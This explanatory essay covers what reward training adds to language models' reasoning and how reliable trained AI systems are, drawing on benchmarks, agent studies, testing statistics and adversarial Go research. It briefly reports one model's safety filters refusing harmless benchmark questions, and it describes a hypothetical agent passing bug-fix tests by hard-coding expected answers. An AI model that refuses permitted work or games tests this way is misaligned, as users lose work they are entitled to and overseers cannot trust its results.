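For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's weight in training was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, leaving the formatting reward aside, if 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the question doesn't change the model.

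Over about 10,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while reviewing its steps, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

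The reasoning also became hard to read, partly because it switched between Chinese and English. For the main release, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. Rewarding correct answers had made the model more competent, but its developers had to use other methods to make its reasoning more human-like.

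Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged from pure reinforcement learning. However, they report in their appendix that the pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They write that pre-training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 93% of the time, so training nearly always has a correct answer to reward.

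### Why an agent would learn to think

Thinking produces no reward and doesn't change the world, so it isn't obvious why reward training should strengthen it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, to work out when reward training strengthens thinking.

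The "thought MDP" adds thought states and thought actions to a standard Markov decision process (MDP). A thought state is part of the agent's internal state and affects which action it chooses. A thought action takes one time step and changes the thought state without changing the environment or the reward. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and writing another token of reasoning is a thought action.

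Hanna and Corrado first prove that an optimal policy never takes thought actions. They assume that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty, and that some positive reward is always reachable. Suppose an optimal agent took k thought actions and then acted. Acting immediately would earn the same rewards k steps sooner, so with a discount factor of γ, the original plan was worth only γᵏ times as much and therefore wasn't optimal.

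An agent that is still learning may do better by thinking. In Hanna and Corrado's example, a corridor has ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end, and γ is 0.9. The agent has two thought states and can switch between them with a thought action. Its initial policy always moves left, away from the goal, in the first state and always moves right in the second.

Suppose that reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, and that the agent is five moves away in the first thought state.

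| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep following the initial policy | 0 |
| Move right once, then follow the initial policy | 0 |
| Switch thought state, then move right five times | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| Move right five times without thinking | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |

The last plan is the best, but the learning method can't find it immediately. Hanna and Corrado use policy iteration, which improves a policy by choosing the single action that would be best if the agent followed its old policy afterwards. A single move to the right is worthless if the agent then turns back, so the first round of improvement selects thinking, which switches the agent to a policy that reaches the goal.

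In each square, thinking first is better than moving right immediately until the policy for the next square moves right without thinking, so the direct route spreads backwards from the goal. After four rounds, the agent goes straight to the goal from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is further away. After ten rounds, it has stopped thinking altogether.

Hanna and Corrado also prove the general result that an improvement step replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if the agent's existing policy already has a higher value in the new thought state than in the old one. In this model, thinking lets the agent use a better policy that it already contains.

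The result that optimal agents don't think depends on the agent being able to store the best action for every state. A language model can't store the answer to every sum, so it may need to think no matter how long it is trained. Hanna and Corrado suggest investigating whether thinking is more useful to agents with limited capacity.

They also tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge. They gave 11 open models 1,000 problems, each asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers. In one version the model had to give the total immediately, and in the other the prompt included the running totals. Every model did better with the running totals. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%, and Tulu-2-7b, which improved the least, rose from 0.3% to 28.5%.

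The condition therefore holds for these sums, because the models already had a much better policy when given the right working. But Hanna and Corrado supplied that working, and it left only one addition to do. They didn't train the models to produce the working, so the test doesn't measure how easily reward would have taught them to.

In a small simulation by Hanna and Corrado, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid first learned by imitation to go to the bottom right corner after the signal A and the top left corner after B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order, and let it produce the signals itself. It learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B and go to the second. A pre-trained agent that couldn't produce the signals learned much more slowly, and agents without pre-training never learned, whether or not they could produce the signals.

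### Pass@k and what the base model could already do

If reward only makes existing abilities easier to reach, the model from before reward training, called the base model, should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collect n answers, of which c are correct, and calculate:

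pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers chosen at random are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Average accuracy (pass@1) and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from about 99% to 50%.

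Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For example, after they trained Qwen2.5-7B by RLVR, its pass@1 on hard mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another RL-trained version of the model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

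Lucky guesses could produce some of these successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses would get the right answer at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution from the base model. Luck is less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

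"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the abilities of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, a distilled model, which was trained on a stronger model's worked answers, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

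The improvement in pass@1 still matters a great deal in practice, because a person who can't check the answer to a difficult problem can't use one correct solution hidden among 256 attempts. Even if RLVR only made existing abilities more dependable, it would provide part of what reliable decisions require.

### The effect of a few words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that produce the improvement from RL. At each step, they compared the most likely next token from a base model, Qwen3-4B, with that from its RL-trained version. When the two matched, they generated the next token from the base model as usual. When they differed, they used the RL model's token. Only about 4% of the resulting text came from the RL model, but this hybrid achieved about 90% of the improvement in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems.

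| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 31% | 62% |
| RL-trained model | 20% | 39% | 61% |
| Hybrid | 19% | 42% | 68% |

Some of the important tokens look trivial. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way produced 35% of the improvement from RL. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. Training had affected where the RL model paused to check, and the fixed rule put the word in other places. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the pauses also came at useful points.

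The base model wrote 96% of the hybrid's text, which seems to support Yue and colleagues' view, but each token borrowed from the RL model affected everything that followed, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The hybrid also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did, so the RL model's choices had some value that its own pass@256 didn't show. The hybrid's lead over the base model was less certain statistically. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reward created new lines of reasoning, and they point out that no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model can write.

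### Problems the base model never solved

Problems on which the base model scores zero provide a stronger case for new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts.

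Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't work, because no attempt ever earned a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of RLVR, because the problems that most need new methods provide no signal. Sun and colleagues used much the same remedy as Skinner had with his bowling pigeon. They rewarded the model for the proportion of tests its program passed until it occasionally passed them all, then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

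Anyone who had stopped the training at step 400 would have concluded that reward added nothing. The result shows that RL can teach a model to solve problems it almost certainly couldn't solve before, at least when partial successes lead towards the full solution. In separate tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but they still did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

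### Combining old skills

New reasoning might also come from combining old skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models learn to combine skills through RL. In the paper's tasks, the model predicts how a function changes a string of letters, and then how several functions applied in turn change it.

In other experiments, the combination needed some initial help. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and give the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers' worked examples used two methods, one working forwards through the operations and the other backwards.

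A model that had seen both the forward and backward methods initially used them at random. RL on longer problems trained it to match the method to the kind of problem, and its accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had seen only the forward method stayed at about 58% and never developed the backward one. A model that had seen only the backward method improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited it, but made no progress on the rest. Reward could therefore select and improve methods, but it didn't create any in these experiments.

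Krishnamurthy and colleagues then made chains of problems in which each answer became part of the next problem. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five if the worked examples had included chains of two, but otherwise RL made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that this lack of improvement is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar pattern with sequences of four string functions. A model trained directly with RL stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained on examples of combining functions started at 40% to 48%, and RL then raised its accuracy to between 50% and 61%.

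The tasks a model practises during RL also matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

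The clearest evidence that reward can build new strategies comes from a model that never saw human text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) pre-trained a model on sequences of symbols, in which each step either replaced a symbol with a longer string or did the reverse. The researchers knew every rule in the training data, so they could tell when the model used a valid shortcut that wasn't among them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which describes the same kind of experiment, reports that rewarding correct final answers taught a model to combine the basic steps into larger ones. The model could then solve problems that it had rarely solved before reward training, even when given far more attempts.

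*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile much of this. It argues that RLVR makes a model better at the parts of a task it can already do, which lets it complete longer solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 90 million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would find the solution, even though the model can already do every step. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about once in eight attempts.

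In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the question as debated. By then, the evidence was against a strict form of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, since training with reward had enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed in every attempt or almost never solved. But in the successful experiments, the model already had useful parts of the solution or received credit for partial progress. Most of these experiments also used small models and artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much reward contributes to the largest systems.

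### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had no human games to learn from, so its playing style can't be a selection from human play. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

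This is the best evidence that reward can create sophisticated decisions without human examples. It is also evidence that these decisions may be better than people's but not much like them.

Self-play also avoids the problem of missing rewards. An agent playing a copy of itself wins about half the time at every stage, so it always has successes to learn from, and its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way and, like AlphaProof, had an exact check on every result. Nobody can raise a child or negotiate a treaty millions of times with an exact check on each result.

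Yue and colleagues point out that language has vastly more possible actions than Go. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token passages, almost all of them nonsense. Pre-training makes sensible text likely enough for the model to earn rewards, but Yue and colleagues think it also keeps the model close to the kinds of reasoning it has already seen.

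An agent can win a competitive game without knowing how people usually behave, but it often needs that knowledge to cooperate with them. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents by self-play on a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agents worked well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, whose habits they had not encountered in training. An agent trained with a model of human players, built from records of their games, worked better with people.

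### What human text supplies

Human writing gives a language model much of the information about people that AlphaGo Zero lacked. It contains proofs, excuses, arguments, medical advice, novels about jealousy and a good deal of explicit psychology. Predicting it well requires some information about how people reason and what they want. A network trained to predict this writing could learn regularities that no designer wrote down, although the writing doesn't give designers a theory of the mind.

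Some of the behaviour that people credit to reward training is present before that training begins. Yue and colleagues print a solution that Qwen2.5-7B generated, before any RLVR, to a problem about how many residents of a town own four different things. The model's first attempt gave a negative number of residents. It then generated text saying that this was impossible and that there must be an error, tried again and eventually reached the correct answer, 73. Guo and colleagues found this kind of backtracking striking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

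The same solution shows that a reward for the final answer can miss mistakes in the reasoning. Qwen's last attempt had the right equation, but it added up the owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the final answer was correct. RLVR would have strengthened the whole solution, including the mistakes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning can be easy to check and still have no effect on its answer. So a model that has learned to write like a person thinking aloud may be reaching its answers some other way.

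DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training combined human text, reward and an automatic check, so its success can't show that reward alone would have been enough. For much the same reason, Sutton doesn't count language models as support for his position. The symbol-rewriting experiments suggest that RL needs a starting policy with the right basic skills, but that those skills don't have to come from people. For general reasoning in language, though, developers have so far relied on human text to supply them.

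To measure how much of a model's reasoning comes from reward and how much from human text, researchers would have to vary the reward and the pre-training data separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could do something like this because their model was small and they controlled the worked examples. Outsiders can't do it with the strongest commercial systems, including those that have produced new mathematics, because the leading laboratories don't fully disclose how they train them. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for publication in *Nature*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls this rare for an AI company, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a call for other firms to do the same. But DeepSeek has not published its full pre-training data, so nobody outside the company can check which kinds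 of reasoning the data contained.

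## How reliable trained systems are outside their training conditions

AI systems trained on human text and reward can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, but they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Most published scores measure peak ability, the hardest thing a system can do at least once, but anyone who hands a decision to a system depends on its reliability.

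### Peak ability in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

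Levent Alpöge and Claude worked together on the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and the setting in which to combine them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an article by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

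OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

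Benchmark scores have risen just as fast. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

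These results refute several sceptical forecasts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for the Riemann proof was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the proof appeared. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. The proofs also refute the view that failures on compositional benchmarks meant networks could never sustain a long argument. Sutton's claim that generative AI can't make real discoveries is also wrong, at least for models that work with an outside checker.

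One sceptical claim about AI has not yet been refuted. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

An unreliable system can also be unusually useful for finding proofs, because a checker can discard its failed attempts. A system that finds a valid proof on only 1% of its attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, Live Science reported in September, and needed only one correct proof. A freelance client gets one delivery and has no checker, and the best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly six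 in ten freelance projects.

### Simple questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, is the most direct measurement of reliability. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

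Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. They estimate it by drawing four of the six answers to each question at random.

| Correct answers out of six | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that four are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
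| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

The family score multiplies the four figures in the last column, so small differences in single-try accuracy become large differences in the family score. A model that answers one question incorrectly once in six tries, and always answers the other three correctly, scores 33% for the family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
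| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five average about 86% on the strict score. All of them answered at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether. Claude Opus 5.5 lost some points because safety filters blocked harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score to 67.4%.

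Across the 18 models in the main comparison, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Taking the most common of several answers can correct occasional errors, but it can't help with questions the model always gets wrong. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are on questions it always gets wrong. Giving it four tries instead of one raised its chance of success only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

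Asking several models the same question is of limited help, because they tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once but had little trouble with the other three variants. The pigeons that sorted tissue slides did much better as a group than alone, but voting works that well only if the voters make different mistakes.

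About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning didn't help much with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

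Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots and doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, and the variants were about as hard for them as the originals.

### How people do on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues also gave the original questions to people, who worked alone with pen and paper but no calculator. On the questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, typically after about a minute. Each of the best nine models scored higher on a single try, although the models' scores also include the variants. The 90.8% figure probably overstates how well people do on such questions, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three out of four people solved.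 On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

Nobody measured how people would do on the strict test, so we can't conclude that the models are less reliable than people at these tasks. If someone had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each of four questions right, they would get all four right about 68% of the time, even with only one try at each. The independence is a guess, and a careful person with time to check would do better, since many of the human errors were careless, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

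The models' mistakes are not human-like. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest. A supervisor who chooses which answers to double-check by how hard they would find the questions themselves will often check the wrong ones.

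### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An agent that browses the web or changes a customer's booking has many more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail.

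Over two years, agents became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models estimated their success rates more accurately than older ones, but on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their own attempts had failed.

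Part of the plateau may come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. A newer model that succeeds on four runs out of five scores only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, although any customer would prefer it to the model that always fails. The definition usefully separates consistency from ability, but it also lets a model's score fall when the model starts to solve hard tasks.

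Their newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are several releases behind the best models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are more consistent on single questions. Establishing whether they are also more consistent on long tasks would require new measurements.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks need a far lower error rate than short ones. The table shows how often an agent would finish without an error if its steps were independent and it couldn't recover from a mistake.

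| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is hardly noticeable in a short conversation, but it turns an agent that usually fails at a hundred-step task into one that usually succeeds. If a task becomes ten times longer, the error rate must fall roughly tenfold to keep the same chance of success.

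Real agents can often recover from errors, which makes them much more likely to finish long tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a check catches nine out of ten of its errors in time for it to try again. Only about 0.1% of steps then end in an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Programming offers many such checks, because faulty code often fails to run or fails a test. This is probably one reason agents can work on software for so long.

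Outside its training conditions, an agent has to notice its own mistakes. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, says that models still limit research and engineering where their judgement is weaker or they can't check their own work well enough. An engineer using such a model can write far more code than before without becoming a hundred times as productive.

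### What a clean test record can prove

A designer without a theory of how a system decides has to rely heavily on testing it. If a system fails once in every 1,000 cases, the probability that it passes all of 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After a single failure, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to be as confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

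Testing a trained system to see how often it fails is good enough for a program that recommends films. Much more testing is needed when failures kill people, because people rarely make fatal mistakes and the system must be shown to do at least as well. American road deaths came to about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven, according to a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. If the company changed the software during that time, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

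Aviation is stricter still. The US regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft, so engineers also analyse the design. They can list the ways a component might fail and work out the consequences, and the regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. Nobody can yet do an equivalent analysis for a large neural network, and this is where the lack of a theory matters most.

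The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. For example, 3,000 drives without a failure in sunny weather put no limit on the failure rate in snow.

### An opponent who looks for the weak spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, and plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the second program.

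The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. A competent human player can anticipate this trap. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood a freshly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. So the programs had learned to handle the examples they were shown but had not fully learned to handle variations of them.

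KataGo could have won 3,000 games in a row against professionals, and the 3/n rule would then have put its failure rate against similar opponents below 1 in 1,000. That estimate would have been correct, but it would not have applied to games against Pelrine. Systems are also easier to defend in Go, which has fixed rules, perfect information and an exact score. An agent that reads email from strangers has none of these advantages. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study.

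### The same behaviour from a different process

The philosopher Ned Block made a more general objection to judging a mind by its behaviour. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because, in his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.

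Nobody could build this machine. Even if each remark had only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 100 remarks could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the behaviourist claim that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. His argument is weaker as a warning to engineers, because a real network is too small to store every case.

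Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying behaviour with better tests. They accept that agents with the same score can differ in important ways. For example, two agents might both pass all the tests for a bug fix, one by repairing the fault and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. Someone could tell them apart by reading their edits or giving them a new case. They cite a similar result in robotics, where walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning got much worse when their sensors were noisy. A simple rhythmic controller with a competitive score on the usual benchmarks kept working because it didn't use the sensors.

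In response to the thesis that reward is enough, they also argue that a well-chosen reward might produce intelligent behaviour during training, but an agent's reward doesn't show how the agent earned it or what it will do when conditions change. They propose testing agents by varying one feature of a situation at a time and recording whole sequences of actions. Cherep and colleagues did this with web-shopping agents and found them much more sensitive than human shoppers to prices, ratings and nudges.

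Their proposal can't defeat Block's argument completely. They define a behavioural test as a measurement of what an agent does, so no such test could separate two agents that would act identically in every situation. But someone who only wants reliable decisions doesn't need to separate those two. The practical difficulty arises when agents would act differently in a situation nobody has thought to create, as KataGo and a human expert did. An accurate account of the process inside the agent would help mainly because testers could use it to decide which situations to create.

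### Tasks that nobody can rerun

The hardest conditions to test are also the hardest to train for. Patel explained why in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), will give the models general skills that carry over to everything else. Patel observed that models had been slow to improve at using ordinary websites and apps, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through.

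Patel's explanation is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A developer can make a thousand copies of a software project and let a thousand agents attempt the same change, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Companies can build imitation websites to practise on, and Patel expected this to solve the problem for computer use. But nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new business and run it a thousand times with small variations. The result may also take years to arrive, and by then it is hard to tell which decision caused it.

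People can learn from such experience because they need so little of it. Patel roughly estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as humans during training, though he accepts that they learn much faster from what they read within a session. He wrote that whether RLVR alone would generalise to tasks like these was "an open empirical question". He took one discouraging hint from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

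Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was more optimistic. In the September debate, he said that RL already generalises in practice, but he thought a lasting gap between training environments and the real world was the most likely technical reason for progress to disappoint.

In November Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Fast progress in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence, wide knowledge and willingness to try many combinations of known ideas. Researchers can also check an improvement to a training method by running it and measuring the result.

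This is consistent with Patel's June argument, because AI research is a grindable task, and success there wouldn't show that RLVR generalises to tasks that aren't grindable. Patel hopes that automated researchers will invent better ways to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't do his video editor's job. He also answers an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that general measures already exist, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen.

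He calls that one of the main remaining differences between people and AI, but gives no figures. The comparison also depends on whether imagined games count as practice, because EfficientZero, which beat human testers after two hours of Atari play, ran dozens of them for every step of the real game. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. An AI could beat a game without learning it quickly, so a fair comparison would also have to record how much each player had practised.

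## Whether rewarding behaviour produces the intended motives

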